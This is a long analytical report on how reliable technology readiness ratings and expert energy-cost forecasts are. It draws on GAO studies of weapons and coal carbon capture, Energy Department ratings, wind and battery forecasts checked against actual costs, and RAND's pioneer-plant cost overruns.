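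Averaging the levels of a program's parts can hide one immature part that holds up the rest. Dubos and colleagues considered using the lowest level instead but wanted the measure to reflect how much each part mattered. Conrow sees no particular reason to weight by cost, and Kenley and El-Khoury prefer the minimum when important parts are developed in parallel. Conrow's *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011) replies to Dubos and colleagues' assertions about schedule risk.

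Conrow's remedy was to have experts compare the levels in pairs and derive a scale with meaningful distances between them. This takes 36 judgments of how much more mature one level is than another, so it brings back the subjectivity of rating scales. El-Khoury and Kenley (2020) still consider the simple models robust and the ambitious ones more useful but less robust. GAO's comparison of mature with immature programs is simple in this sense because it assumes only that the levels are in order, not that they are evenly spaced.

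### Hindsight and ambition

The managers in GAO's 1999 study knew how their projects had turned out when they rated them. A manager whose sensor had caused years of delay could easily remember it as less mature than it had seemed at the time. Suppose that true levels vary with a standard deviation of one level, that ordinary scatter adds another level, and that managers mark down their ratings by half a level for each standard deviation of overrun. If maturity had no connection with overruns at all, the ratings and the overruns would still correlate at

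$$\frac{-0.5}{\sqrt{1+1+0.25}}\approx -0.33.$$

The 2006 figures may also contain some of this error, since GAO could not always reconstruct a weapon's maturity at decisions made many years before.

Ambition can also produce a correlation between immaturity and overruns. GAO observed in 1999 that new weapon programs are under pressure to promise high performance, which brings in unproven technology, and low cost. They will probably exceed that cost. If ambition correlates at 0.6 with both immaturity and overruns, the two will correlate at 0.36 even if neither affects the other. Waiting for a mature technology would then do little to prevent the overrun. The Comanche program is some evidence against this explanation, because its less mature parts gave more trouble within a single ambitious program, but their ratings also came from managers who knew the outcome.

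Overruns depend on the estimate as well as on the work. If planners responded to a low rating by allowing enough extra time, the program would finish on schedule and the rating would seem to have predicted nothing. Dubos and colleagues suspect that this happened in the programs that started at levels 4 and 5 and still finished almost on time.

### How scatter hides a real link

Random errors in the ratings weaken the correlation with outcomes. Write a rating as $X=T+E$, where $T$ is the right level and $E$ is scatter unrelated to $T$ or to the outcome $Y$. The scatter adds to the spread of the ratings but not to their covariance with the outcome, so

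$$\text{corr}(X,Y)=\frac{\text{cov}(T,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X}=\rho\sqrt{r_X},$$

where $\rho$ is the true correlation and $r_X$ is the reliability of the ratings. If the true correlation is 0.6 in size, the reliability is 0.5 and the outcomes are measured perfectly, the observed correlation is $0.6\times\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.42$. The share of variation that the ratings explain falls by half, from 36 percent to 18.

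The last column of the table gives the number of programs a study needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the link at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Reliability of the ratings | Observed correlation | Programs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no scatter) | 0.60 | 20 |
| 0.80 (about 15 of Townes's raters) | 0.54 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 42 |
| 0.21 (one of Townes's raters) | 0.27 | 102 |

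With 32 programs and ratings as unreliable as a single rater's in Townes's pilot, a researcher would detect this fairly strong link only about one time in three.

Outcomes are also measured with error. If the ratings have reliability $r_X$ and the outcomes $r_Y$, a true correlation of $\rho$ is observed as $\rho\sqrt{r_X r_Y}$. With a rating reliability of 0.5 and an outcome reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.6 would be observed as 0.35. Eleven of the 26 programs whose cost growth GAO tracked in 2006 had not yet reached their critical design review. In 29 programs that had completed development, about 70 percent of the cost growth came after that review. GAO was therefore comparing some programs before most of their overruns had appeared.

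Scatter in the ratings may therefore have hidden a real link between maturity and cost growth in Katz's data. Unreliable ratings can't be the whole explanation, because similar ratings did predict delay. Either maturity is more weakly related to cost growth than to delay, or cost growth is a noisier measure. Changes in the number of weapons ordered are one likely source of noise, and nine of GAO's 26 programs had cut their orders since the first estimate.

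The formula also gives a minimum for reliability. A true correlation cannot be larger than 1, so the reliability of a set of ratings must be at least the square of its correlation with the outcome. If NASA's starting levels explain 20 to 40 percent of the variation in slippage, their reliability was at least 0.2 to 0.4. This holds only if the levels were assigned before the schedules slipped. Dubos and colleagues took their data from an earlier study of NASA's cost growth and do not say when the levels were assigned.

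## Maturity ratings of energy technologies

For years the US Department of Energy, which also funds unproven technology on a large scale, had few maturity ratings. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required new coal plants to halve their carbon dioxide emissions by 2025, or sooner if carbon capture and storage spread quickly. This technology separates carbon dioxide from a plant's gases and injects it deep underground. Two senators asked GAO how mature it was.

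### Nineteen experts and a scale based on plant size

GAO's *Coal Power Plants* (2010) reports that the Department of Energy could not tell Congress consistently how mature its coal technologies were. Its Office of Fossil Energy had at least $681 million for coal research in fiscal 2009, but it had no standard benchmarks or terms for maturity, and it set some of its goals in undefined terms. Officials said that each program knew how mature its own technologies were, which may well have been true, but Congress could not compare one program's assessments with another's. The department replied that its reviews and roadmaps already gave "a very accurate picture".

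GAO therefore developed its own scale with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization funded by electricity producers. The scale's upper levels specify plant sizes, which removes much of the argument over what counts as a representative prototype.

| TRL | Size of coal plant | Carbon dioxide handled per year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 500 megawatts or more | About 3 million tons |
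| 8 | At least 125 megawatts | About 575,000 tons |
| 7 | At least 20 megawatts | 100,000 tons |
| 6 | 0.5 to 20 megawatts | 3,000 to 100,000 tons |
| 5 | Components tested in a coal plant | No figure |

GAO asked 19 stakeholders to use the scale. They came from utilities, technology vendors, universities, industry research and the federal offices that fund the work, so many of them had an interest in how the technologies were rated. The last column of the next table applies GAO's size bands to the largest project GAO names for each technology.

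| Technology | Stakeholders' ratings | Largest project named | Level by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-combustion capture, from a plant's exhaust | Generally 7 or lower | Mountaineer, West Virginia: 20 megawatts | 7, at the boundary |
| Oxy-combustion capture, after burning coal in oxygen | Split between 6 and 7 | Schwarze Pumpe, Germany: 10 megawatts | 6 |
| Pre-combustion capture, from gasified coal | From 2 to 9 | Great Plains, North Dakota: 3 million tons | 9, if it counts |
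| Storage in saline aquifers | Split between 8 and 9 | Sleipner and In Salah: about 1 million tons each | 8 |

The experts disagreed most widely about what to rate. The Great Plains plant gasifies coal and captures carbon dioxide on a commercial scale, but it makes synthetic natural gas, not electricity. Some stakeholders thought it similar enough to a power plant to justify a 9. Others said that nobody had demonstrated pre-combustion capture at a power plant that gasifies coal, and that such a plant would also need turbines suited to hydrogen. The two groups' ratings could differ by seven levels even if they agreed on every fact. GAO left Great Plains out of its count of coal power plants with complete capture and storage systems, and the department objected.

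The two even splits are harder to explain this way. For both oxy-combustion and saline storage, about half the experts chose a level above the one the size bands give. They may have been optimistic, but they may also have known of larger projects, or gone by the word "pilot" or "commercial" instead of the tonnage. Size did not always determine the level, either. Mountaineer's 20 megawatts meet GAO's figure for level 7 but are only 4 percent of a 500-megawatt plant, and GAO's definition requires more than about 5 percent.

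GAO did not publish the individual answers or say how many people rated each technology, so nobody can calculate an ICC. It found the answers generally consistent with a 2009 report from the Global CCS Institute, an international think tank that promotes carbon capture and storage. The agreement is weak confirmation because EPRI contributed to both that report and GAO's scale.

### The Energy Department's 285 projects

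The U.S. Department of Energy accepted GAO's recommendation to develop standard benchmarks. Its *2012 Technology Readiness Assessment* describes three steps: write the benchmarks, rate the research projects, and publish the results. The National Energy Technology Laboratory, which manages the coal research, wrote separate definitions for plant technology and for underground storage. It then reviewed more than 400 active projects and chose 285 to rate. It dropped many small projects and most of those that were only simulation or analysis, but the remainder covered over 90 percent of the research portfolio's value.

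For each project, a primary assessor read the documents and set an initial level. The assessor went over the draft with the project's federal manager and then defended the level at a meeting of the assessment team, which agreed on a rating. The project manager confirmed the rating, or the team adjusted it. The laboratory's technology managers then reviewed the results, followed by the scientists leading the projects.

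The laboratory's flow chart labels the team's assessments "independent", but the team included the laboratory's own project managers, and each project's manager saw its rating twice before the scientists did. This procedure probably did more to reduce scatter than to correct any bias that the laboratory and its researchers shared. The scientists confirmed almost all the ratings. In a few cases they proposed raising the rating by one level, citing new results that the assessors had not seen. The department mentions no scientist who proposed a lower level, although new results can also justify lowering a rating.

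| TRL | Advanced energy systems | Carbon storage | Crosscutting research | Carbon capture | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 22 |
| 3–4 | 92 | 56 | 34 | 39 | 221 |
| 5–6 | 7 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 41 |
| 7–9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All levels | 104 | 72 | 55 | 54 | 285 |

The department reports that the team reached consensus on all 285 ratings, which says little about reliability. With 78 percent of the projects in one band, even two people who sorted them at random into bands of these sizes would agree on

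$$0.077^2+0.775^2+0.144^2+0.004^2\approx 63\text{ percent}$$

of them. Agreement is easy to reach on a portfolio like this, particularly in a meeting where one person has already proposed the answer.

The assessment also left out the projects closest to the senators' question, eight large demonstrations of carbon capture at power and industrial plants. The department was paying for them but decided that ratings would be most useful after each one ended. The table therefore describes the research pipeline, and it would make carbon capture in general look less mature than it was, since established processes no longer needed research grants.

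Under the department's rule, technologies at level 6 or 7 were strong candidates for demonstration, and those at level 5 might be considered for large-scale testing. The department counted 42 technologies at levels 5 to 7 and described them as either strong candidates or ready to be considered. When GAO closed its recommendation as implemented, it recorded all 42 as strong candidates. The published table combines levels 5 and 6, so readers cannot tell how many met the rule for strong candidates.

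### Construction before proof

GAO had already found the same gap in the department's construction work. Its *Department of Energy* (2007) reviewed 12 projects with a combined cost of about $27 billion, most of them for nuclear weapons, materials or waste. Cost estimates for eight had risen by $79 million to $7.9 billion, and nine were behind schedule by nine months to more than 11 years.

Five of the projects were close to starting construction or had just started. Only one director, whose plant would take apart the plutonium cores of weapons, had rated the readiness of each critical technology. That director used a scale from 0 to 10 and had not updated the ratings for over three years. The other four relied on design reviews, risk plans and outside experts.

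Expert reviews can be thorough and still leave the reader unsure how mature a technology is. Outside reviewers of a plant for making reactor fuel from weapons plutonium praised the project's methods and concluded that the technologies should not be a problem. But in the body of their report they raised concerns about readiness, without explaining how these fit the conclusion. GAO had to ask the project director, technical experts and one of the reviewers, whose answers seemed to support the conclusion. A rating for each technology, with the evidence beside it, would have made the reviewers' position clearer.

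At Hanford in Washington State, the department was building a plant to treat radioactive waste stored in underground tanks. The design used pulse jet mixers to help prepare the waste for processing. Nobody had used them for this purpose before, and they failed to perform as expected in tests after construction had begun. The redesign cost about $225 million and delayed the plant by more than a year.

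The mixers are good evidence for testing before building, but they account for only about 3 percent of the plant's $7.9 billion cost increase. The department complained that GAO had blamed project management in general but recommended a remedy only for technology assessment. The complaint has some force, because GAO found weak oversight by the department in all nine troubled projects and poor contractor management in eight, while problems in developing and integrating technology contributed to six.

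An earlier failure at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina shows that a large test on real waste can look like strong evidence of maturity if raters overlook its results. In 1983 the department used a tank holding 500,000 gallons of liquid waste to test a process for separating out highly radioactive material. The test produced more benzene, an explosive and toxic chemical, than the tank's instruments could register, but managers went ahead with the project. In 1985 they expected to build the facility in about three years for $32 million. The department suspended the project in 1998, after spending almost $500 million, because it did not work safely or efficiently enough.

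GAO recommended that technologies reach level 7 before the department approved a preliminary design and a firm cost estimate, and level 7 or preferably 8 before construction. The department agreed but wanted a trial first. Its environmental office had dropped an earlier rating process because it found the work too burdensome.

The department soon adopted the scale. EFCOG (2011), a group of its contractors, lists readiness assessments among the tools that a department order requires in external project reviews. But a rating does not stop a project from going ahead too early. Nextgov's *Energy risks prematurely approving technologies for uranium processing, GAO says* (2010) reports auditors' concern that, although the department was rating the technologies for a new uranium plant in Tennessee, officials might make critical design decisions and start building before they had reasonable assurance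 that everything would work.

### How the published catalogs make their ratings

Several organizations now publish maturity ratings that investors and governments can look up. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, runs a free database of 640 technology designs and components. The IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) reports that the agency's analysts and experts from its international research programs update the ratings every year. The ratings run from 1 to 11, according to Belousova's *An interactive guide on pure ETP technologies*. Level 9 means a technology is commercially available. For higher levels, the IEA considers whether the technology's use is growing in key markets, and then whether it has spread widely in several regions without special support.

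The Global CCS Institute's *State of the Art* (Barlow, 2026) compiles entries from more than 90 suppliers of carbon capture and storage technology, who rate their own products against a nine-level table. Entry is free, but a product must be at level 5 or above, so a supplier whose product is on the border between levels 4 and 5 has a reason to report a 5. The Institute says it does not endorse the suppliers' performance claims and warns readers not to base investments on them.

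Other publications describe maturity in words. *Carbon Capture, Utilisation and Storage in the European Union* (Martinez Castilla, Tumara and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's research center, describes capture with solvents (absorption) and with solid sorbents (adsorption) as commercially available. *Powering Direct Air Capture* (Prats-Salvado, Monnerie and Sattler, 2025) calls the liquid and solid methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air "mature", without giving a level.

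| Technology | Source | Published rating | Who rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent capture | GAO, post-combustion at coal plants, 2010 | Generally 7 or lower | 19 stakeholders |
| Solvent capture | U.S. Department of Energy, 18 post-combustion projects, 2012 | 2 at level 2, 14 at 3–4, 2 at 5–6 | Government laboratory |
| Solvent capture | Barlow, Air Liquide's amine processes, 2026 | 8–9 | The supplier |
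| Solvent capture | Martinez Castilla and colleagues, 2025 | Commercially available | Commission researchers |
| Sorbent capture | U.S. Department of Energy, 13 post-combustion projects, 2012 | 1 at level 2, 8 at 3–4, 4 at 5–6 | Government laboratory |
| Sorbent capture | Barlow, Linde's pressure-swing process, 2026 | At least 5 | The supplier |
| Sorbent capture | Martinez Castilla and colleagues, 2025 | Commercially available | Commission researchers |
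| Direct air capture | Barlow, systems from CNPC, GE Vernova and Atoco, 2026 | At least 5 | The suppliers |
| Direct air capture | Prats-Salvado and colleagues, 2025 | Mature | The review's authors |
| Small modular reactor | IEA, 2026 | "On the cusp of commercial availability" | IEA analysts and outside experts |

### Why the published ratings differ

Ratings of solvent capture run from level 2 to level 9, but most of this range can be explained by differences in what was rated rather than in judgment. The department's 18 projects were research, often on new solvents, whereas Air Liquide sells processes based on amines, a long-established family of chemicals. One of the department's solvent projects was attached to an existing 25-megawatt pilot plant, which would be large enough for level 7 on GAO's scale. The department put the project at 5–6, presumably because it was rating the heat recovery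 that researchers were adding to the plant.

GAO's rating of "7 or lower" and Air Liquide's rating of "8–9" are closer in subject, and 16 years of further development may explain the whole gap. But Air Liquide's entry also covers two uses. It cites more than 85 commercial amine units but does not list how many treat exhaust gas and how many treat synthesis gas, a mixture made from fuel before burning. Nearly the same distinction accounted for the difference between ratings of 2 and 9 among GAO's stakeholders.

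The scales differ as well. Level 9 in the Institute's table means "normal commercial service" at any size. Air Liquide's largest single unit handles 5,000 tons of carbon dioxide a day, or about 1.8 million tons a year, which is level 8 by GAO's size bands. The department's 2012 definitions accept the equivalent of 200 megawatts for level 9, while GAO required 500. A 250-megawatt unit in routine service could therefore be a 9 for the department and an 8 for GAO, even if the raters agreed on everything else. Any remaining difference in judgment, such as a supplier rating its own product generously, cannot be measured because it cannot be separated from the effects of date, scale and subject.

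The term "sorbent capture" also covers both new laboratory materials and established industrial processes, so one source can rate it "commercially available" and another "level 3–4" without contradiction. Linde's "at least 5" is only the minimum for entry to the catalog and is consistent with both ratings.

When Prats-Salvado and colleagues call the liquid and solid methods of direct air capture "mature", they probably mean that these are the best developed of their kind, since few such technologies have reached the scale of a pilot plant. The suppliers' entries imply level 5 or higher, but only for particular machines. A reader who took "mature" to mean level 9 would see a gap of up to four levels that may not exist.

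The IEA's description of small modular reactors suggests level 8, one step short of commercial availability. The same commentary lists advanced fission reactors among earlier-stage technologies, and many small modular designs are advanced reactors. A single level for the whole group would hide these differences in maturity. The IEA also notes that the outlook for small reactors depends on community acceptance, which a maturity level does not measure.

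The IEA's two extra levels also make catalogs harder to compare. A technology at level 9 on a nine-level scale might be a 9, 10 or 11 in the IEA's guide. The difference is large in practice, since about 115 technologies in the guide are commercially available but not yet in real use. Almost 80 of them reached level 9 more than five years ago, and about half of the 115 involve hydrogen, carbon capture, or efficiency and electrification in buildings.

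### One number, no rater and no spread

Most published energy ratings give a single level or a short range, with no record of who chose it or whether anyone disagreed. A range can be mistaken for a measure of disagreement. For example, Air Liquide rates its cryogenic capture process, which separates carbon dioxide by cooling, at 7–9. The entry covers four versions for different kinds of gas and lists a plant at Port-Jérôme, France, as the only full-scale cryogenic capture plant in operation. The range probably reflects differences between the versions, so it doesn't show how far raters would disagree about any one of them.

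Ratings also change without a clear record. The IEA's *ETP Clean Energy Technology Guide* warns that its entries often change between downloads, so a level quoted from it is hard to interpret without a date. The guide reflects the views of the IEA's staff, and member countries may disagree.

The yearly updates could provide a cheap test of scatter. The IEA reports that about 40 percent of almost 400 pre-commercial designs have moved up to a higher stage of maturity since 2020, but it gives no figure for those that moved down. Suppose a technology has not changed, and each rating is independently one level too low a quarter of the time, right half the time, and one level too high a quarter of the time. A second rating will then be lower than the first with probability

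$$\tfrac14\times\tfrac34+\tfrac12\times\tfrac14=\tfrac{5}{16}\approx 31\text{ percent},$$

and higher equally often. If downgrades turned out to be very rare, either the ratings would be precise or the experts would be starting from last year's level and changing it only for good news. Asking a few experts to rate some entries without seeing the old level would distinguish the two.

The Energy Department may have better data in its files. Its 2012 assessors recorded an initial level for each of the 285 projects before the team met and a final one later, but the department published only the final ratings, grouped into bands. If the meetings did not bias ratings up or down, they should have raised about as many as they lowered. If 40 ratings changed, for example, 28 or more increases would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

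## Expert forecasts of energy costs checked against what happened

A cost forecast gives an amount and a year, so anyone can check later whether it was too high or too low. A published maturity level is harder to check and can stay in a catalog for years without anyone proving it wrong. Researchers have collected many cost forecasts for energy technologies, and the actual costs are now known for some of them.

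### Obtaining a median and a range

In an expert elicitation, a structured interview or survey, the expert usually gives three numbers for each quantity, such as the future cost of wind power. The expert thinks the real cost has a 10 percent chance of being below the low number, an equal chance of being above or below the middle number (the median), and a 10 percent chance of being above the high number. If experts judge their own uncertainty well, 80 percent of real outcomes will fall between the low and high numbers.

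Experts tend to make their uncertainty ranges too narrow, and interviewers try to prevent this. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini's *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence* describes an online survey on nuclear power by Harvard researchers. The experts first saw a well-known figure showing how badly scientists had judged their own uncertainty about the speed of light. They gave their high and low estimates before the median, and then had to imagine ways the truth could fall outside the range.

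Nemet and colleagues pooled 16 elicitations, in which 169 experts had estimated the 2030 costs of nuclear power, biofuels, bioelectricity, solar power and carbon capture. They measured each expert's uncertainty as

$$U=\frac{P_{90}-P_{10}}{P_{50}},$$

where the three terms are the high, low and median estimates. An expert who answers $40, $50 and $70 has a $U$ of 0.6.

Experts interviewed in person gave ranges 33 percent wider than those who answered online or by mail, after adjusting for the technology and the expert's background. Their best-case costs were also lower. Academics and government experts were generally less confident than those in private firms, and Europeans were more confident than Americans, mainly because of their answers on biofuels. Asking experts to assume more public research money lowered their best-case costs but sometimes widened their ranges. A published range therefore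 depends partly on which experts were asked and how. The forecasts are for 2030, so it is too early to tell which group is closest to the truth.

Estimates also spread out as experts look further ahead. *Water electrolysis*, a review of devices that split water to make hydrogen, reports cost estimates from a panel of 22 people from industry and academia. For the established alkaline design, the panel put the 2015 cost at $900 to $1,300 per kilowatt and the 2030 cost at $450 to $950. For a newer design that uses a polymer membrane, the 2030 estimates ranged from $300 to $1,500, a fivefold difference.

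### Wind power became cheaper than the low estimates

*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports the cost forecasts of 163 wind specialists who answered a 2015 survey. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compares those forecasts with actual levelized costs, which spread the cost of building and running a wind farm over the electricity it produces.

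From 2014 to 2019, the levelized cost of onshore wind fell by 28 to 36 percent, depending on the source, and that of offshore wind fell by 28 to 49 percent. Both declines were far larger than the median expert had expected, even in the low-cost case. The vast majority of the experts underestimated the declines, so actual costs fell below most of their 80 percent ranges.

These misses are weaker evidence against the forecasts than the number of experts suggests, because they involve only two outcomes, the costs of onshore and offshore wind. If the low estimates were sound and the two outcomes independent, the probability of both costs falling below them would be $0.1\times0.1$, or 1 percent. If the same causes drove both, the probability could be as high as 10 percent. It is probably somewhere between, since onshore and offshore wind shared cheap finance, competitive auctions and larger turbines.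 Wiser and colleagues also caution that five years may be too short a test of forecasts that run to 2050.

Some of the error came from falling interest rates and material prices, because the researchers had told the experts to ignore changes in both. For onshore wind, adjusting for these narrows the gap between forecast and actual costs by only about 5 percent of the levelized cost. Turbine size probably mattered more. The experts correctly named it as the most important source of savings but underestimated how fast it would grow. By 2019, 31 percent of the way through the forecast period, turbines had achieved 44 to 48 percent of the growth forecast for 2030.

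Extrapolating from the past would have done no better. The usual tool is Wright's law, under which the cost $c$ falls with cumulative production $Q$:

$$c(Q)=c_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-w}.$$

Each doubling of production then cuts the cost by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, which equals $1-2^{-w}$. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on past data for 62 technologies, and Wright's law forecast best. Onshore wind had a long-term learning rate of 10 to 20 percent. Between 2014 and 2019 the rate was 35 to 46 percent, which implies that cumulative capacity grew by about three quarters of a doubling. At the historical rates, that much growth would have cut costs by only

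$$1-0.9^{0.75}\approx 8\text{ percent}\quad\text{to}\quad 1-0.8^{0.75}\approx 15\text{ percent}.$$

Offshore wind costs had been rising since 2000, so a curve fitted to them would probably have forecast a further rise. The experts correctly predicted that costs would start to fall, but not how fast.

The experts who came closest had given lower estimates and wider ranges than their colleagues. Those the researchers had identified in advance as leading experts did better on offshore wind, and those with broad knowledge of the whole system did better on onshore wind. The type of organization they worked for made no detectable difference. These findings need some caution, because when the actual cost falls below nearly every estimate, the experts who guessed lowest will be the most accurate, whether they guessed low because of insight or a general tendency to do so.

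Interviewing experts in person produces wider ranges, which might help but would not be enough. If ranges meant to contain 80 percent of outcomes contain only half, and errors are normally distributed around the experts' medians, widening every range by 33 percent would raise the share to about 63 percent. For wind, the medians were also too high, which wider ranges would not correct.

The 140 experts whom Wiser and colleagues surveyed in 2020 started from the new, lower costs. They expected onshore wind in 2050 to cost 43 percent less than the 2015 panel had forecast, and ordinary offshore wind 54 percent less. But they expected costs to fall from their starting point by roughly the same percentage as the earlier panel had. Their onshore forecast implies a learning rate of about 13 percent, close to the long-term average. Expecting the same percentage decline is right if the faster decline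 after 2014 was temporary, and too cautious if it was a lasting change.

### Experts and models on the same technologies

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked expert and model forecasts for six energy technologies against their costs in 2019. The models extrapolated from past data using either Wright's law or a generalized Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year. The models' ranges contained the observed cost much more often than the experts' ranges, and the models' medians were closer to it. Both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

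Some of the models' advantage probably comes from their wider uncertainty ranges. In forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower. Laura Diaz Anadon, who co-wrote the paper, warns in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers one period and that energy technologies are correlated. Six technologies that benefited from the same climate policies give much less evidence than six unrelated ones would.

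Newer evidence shows that experts also overestimated battery costs. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a paper on electric trucks, cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that together put battery packs at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Pack prices reached that level in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many published projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

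The truck paper's preferred learning curve has costs falling 28 percent with each doubling of production, to $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The curve fits past prices almost perfectly, but a forecast also needs an assumption about future production. Going from $100 to $27 requires four doublings, which would take only about six years at the past growth rate of 60 percent a year. The 2050 figure therefore seems to assume that growth will slow sharply, and the fit to past prices cannot show when that will happen. Forecasts also depend on the form of the curve. According to *The structure of technological learning*, projections for electrolyzers can differ materially at the same learning rate, depending on whether the modeler assumes that experience with one region or design lowers costs in others.

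The reason for the experts' caution is less clear. Wiser et al. suggest that experts may rely on the same studies and colleagues, which would give them a shared bias. Social pressure may also contribute. The researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent fall in ten years, although solar costs had fallen that fast. Gambhir also warned that prices could stop falling, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon became expensive.

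### Pioneer plants that cost twice the first estimate

Estimates for large industrial plants were wrong in the other direction. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND study for the U.S. Department of Energy, is based on confidential records on 44 North American plants in the chemical, oil and minerals industries. Most of the plants used some technology that nobody had tried at commercial scale. The cost analysis covered 106 estimates for 40 plants, and the table shows each class of estimate as a percentage of the final cost.

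| Estimate | Accuracy that planners usually assumed | Average estimate, as share of actual cost | Range within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0, during research | ±40% | 49% | 27–72% |
| Class 1 | ±30% | 62% | 40–85% |
| Class 2 | ±20% | 78% | 63–92% |
| Class 3 | ±10% | 83% | 71–95% |
| Class 4, engineering complete | ±5% | 93% | 85–101% |

Merrow and colleagues found that the average early estimate of a plant's cost was less than half the final cost, and that even the last estimates were usually too low. These figures exclude the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and deliberate changes to the plant's output. Those factors accounted for only about a quarter of the total underestimate, although people in the industry often blamed them for most of it.

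Many plants also produced less than planned. Financial plans usually assumed that a plant would produce 85 to 95 percent of its design capacity. Of 43 plants with records, 22 failed to reach 85 percent in the second half of their first year, and 23 percent of the plants produced half their capacity or less.

Merrow and colleagues thought the errors in early estimates varied too widely for a simple factor based on the averages, such as doubling every estimate, to correct them. A plant estimated at $100 million will cost between about $140 million and $370 million if its estimate falls within one standard deviation of the class 0 average.

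The errors did follow a pattern, however. With a regression, Merrow and colleagues predicted the ratio $R$ of estimated to actual cost from features that planners can know early:

$$R = 1.12-0.0030N-0.021I-0.011S+0.0011D-0.040P.$$

Here $N$ is the percentage of the estimated cost spent on commercially unproven technology, and $I$ is a rating from 0 to 5 of difficulties with impurities during development. $S$ is the number of process steps, and $D$ is the percentage of three minor cost items that the estimate includes. $P$ runs from 2 to 8 and is higher when engineers know less about the site and the design. If the process is still in research and development, the coefficient on $P$ is $-0.064$ instead of $-0.040$.

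Two hypothetical plants each have six process steps, a $D$ of 36 and a $P$ of 6. The equation gives a ratio of 0.85 for the first, which uses only proven technology and has no trouble with impurities. It gives 0.48 for the second, which is still in development, has half its cost in unproven technology and scores 4 for impurities. If each plant were estimated at $100 million, the final cost would be about $120 million for the first and $210 million for the second.

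The equation explains 83 percent of the variation in the ratio. It might do worse on new plants, because Merrow and colleagues calculated that figure from the same 106 estimates they used to fit the equation, and several estimates often came from one plant. They advised firms to refit it with their own data. The cost increases that GAO later found in the Energy Department's large projects suggest that the underlying problem continued after the study.

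### Expertise and optimism

The plant estimates came from firms' own projects, so their errors are weak evidence of whether knowledge itself makes people optimistic. Tichy (2002) examined this question in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, using two large Delphi surveys of future technology, held in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. Respondents rated their own knowledge of each topic, and those who claimed to know more were more optimistic. Among the experts who rated their knowledge highest, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, particularly about whether an innovation would be realized and whether their side could lead in exploiting it.

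Tichy attributes this to the experts' involvement in their fields and to their habit of underestimating the problems of putting an innovation into use. He recommends panels that mix top specialists with people who know less about the topic. The result fits Ristinen's finding that giving more weight to nanotechnology experts who knew a technology well had a small effect.

But Tichy compares experts with one another, which does not show who was right. In the wind forecasts, some experts were also much more optimistic than others, and the optimistic ones turned out to be more accurate. Adding more cautious generalists to the panel of leading offshore specialists would have made its forecasts worse. Tichy's remedy is sensible where insiders have an interest in promoting a technology or overlook practical obstacles, but it could make forecasts less accurate where insiders have noticed that a technology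 is improving faster than outsiders believe.

Business experts were the most optimistic group in Tichy's surveys and gave the narrowest ranges in many of the energy elicitations, but an expert's affiliation had no detectable relationship with accuracy in the wind forecasts.

### Mass-produced goods and one-off plants

The checks so far suggest a division between technologies that factories produce in large numbers and plants that engineers design one at a time.

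| Forecast | What the forecasters expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind, 2014–2019 | A much smaller fall, even in the low-cost case | Costs fell 28–36% | Too pessimistic |
| Offshore wind, 2014–2019 | A much smaller fall, even in the low-cost case | Costs fell 28–49% | Too pessimistic |
| Battery packs | About $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050 | Reached in 2024 | Too pessimistic |
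| Pioneer plants, cost | The earliest estimates | About twice as much, on average | Too optimistic |
| Pioneer plants, output | At least 85% of capacity | 22 of 43 fell short | Too optimistic |

One explanation is that forecasters in both groups count mainly what they already know. Merrow and colleagues argue that early plant estimates are low because they leave out the many parts that are not yet in the plans, including equipment that nobody has realized the plant will need. Later discoveries then mostly add to the cost. For a product made in thousands of copies, forecasters more often leave out improvements that nobody has invented yet, which mostly reduce the cost. The same habit would lead forecasters to underestimate plant costs and overestimate battery costs.

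Offshore wind fits this pattern less well. Its turbines are made in factories, but each wind farm is also a large construction project at sea, and its costs rose for more than a decade before they fell. The type of technology stayed the same throughout, so the industry's stage of development and the policies around it must also affect costs.

The two sets of forecasts also concern different kinds of cost. Merrow and colleagues compared each plant's estimate with its final cost, while the wind and battery forecasts were of average costs across an industry. The first plant of a new kind can cost twice its estimate even if the tenth costs far less than expected. A fair comparison would need early estimates for individual wind farms, or forecasts of average costs for chemical plants over several decades. The forecasters also had different incentives. Plant estimates help determine whether a project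 gets funded, whereas the wind researchers promised not to attribute individual answers to the experts or their employers.

A more direct test will come in 2030. Meng and colleagues found that the models' forecasts for that year were lower than the experts' for more modular technologies, which are built from many small identical units, and higher for less modular ones. If the models' forecasts prove more accurate for both groups, the division by modularity will have much better support than it has now.

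Even among plants of one kind, the optimism of cost estimates varied too much for a single correction to remove it. On average, the 106 estimates were 78% of the final cost. Correcting them all by that average would leave a typical error of about 19 percentage points in the ratio of estimated to final cost. Correcting each of the five estimate classes separately would leave about 15 points, and Merrow and colleagues' equation, which also uses features of the plant, leaves about 8.

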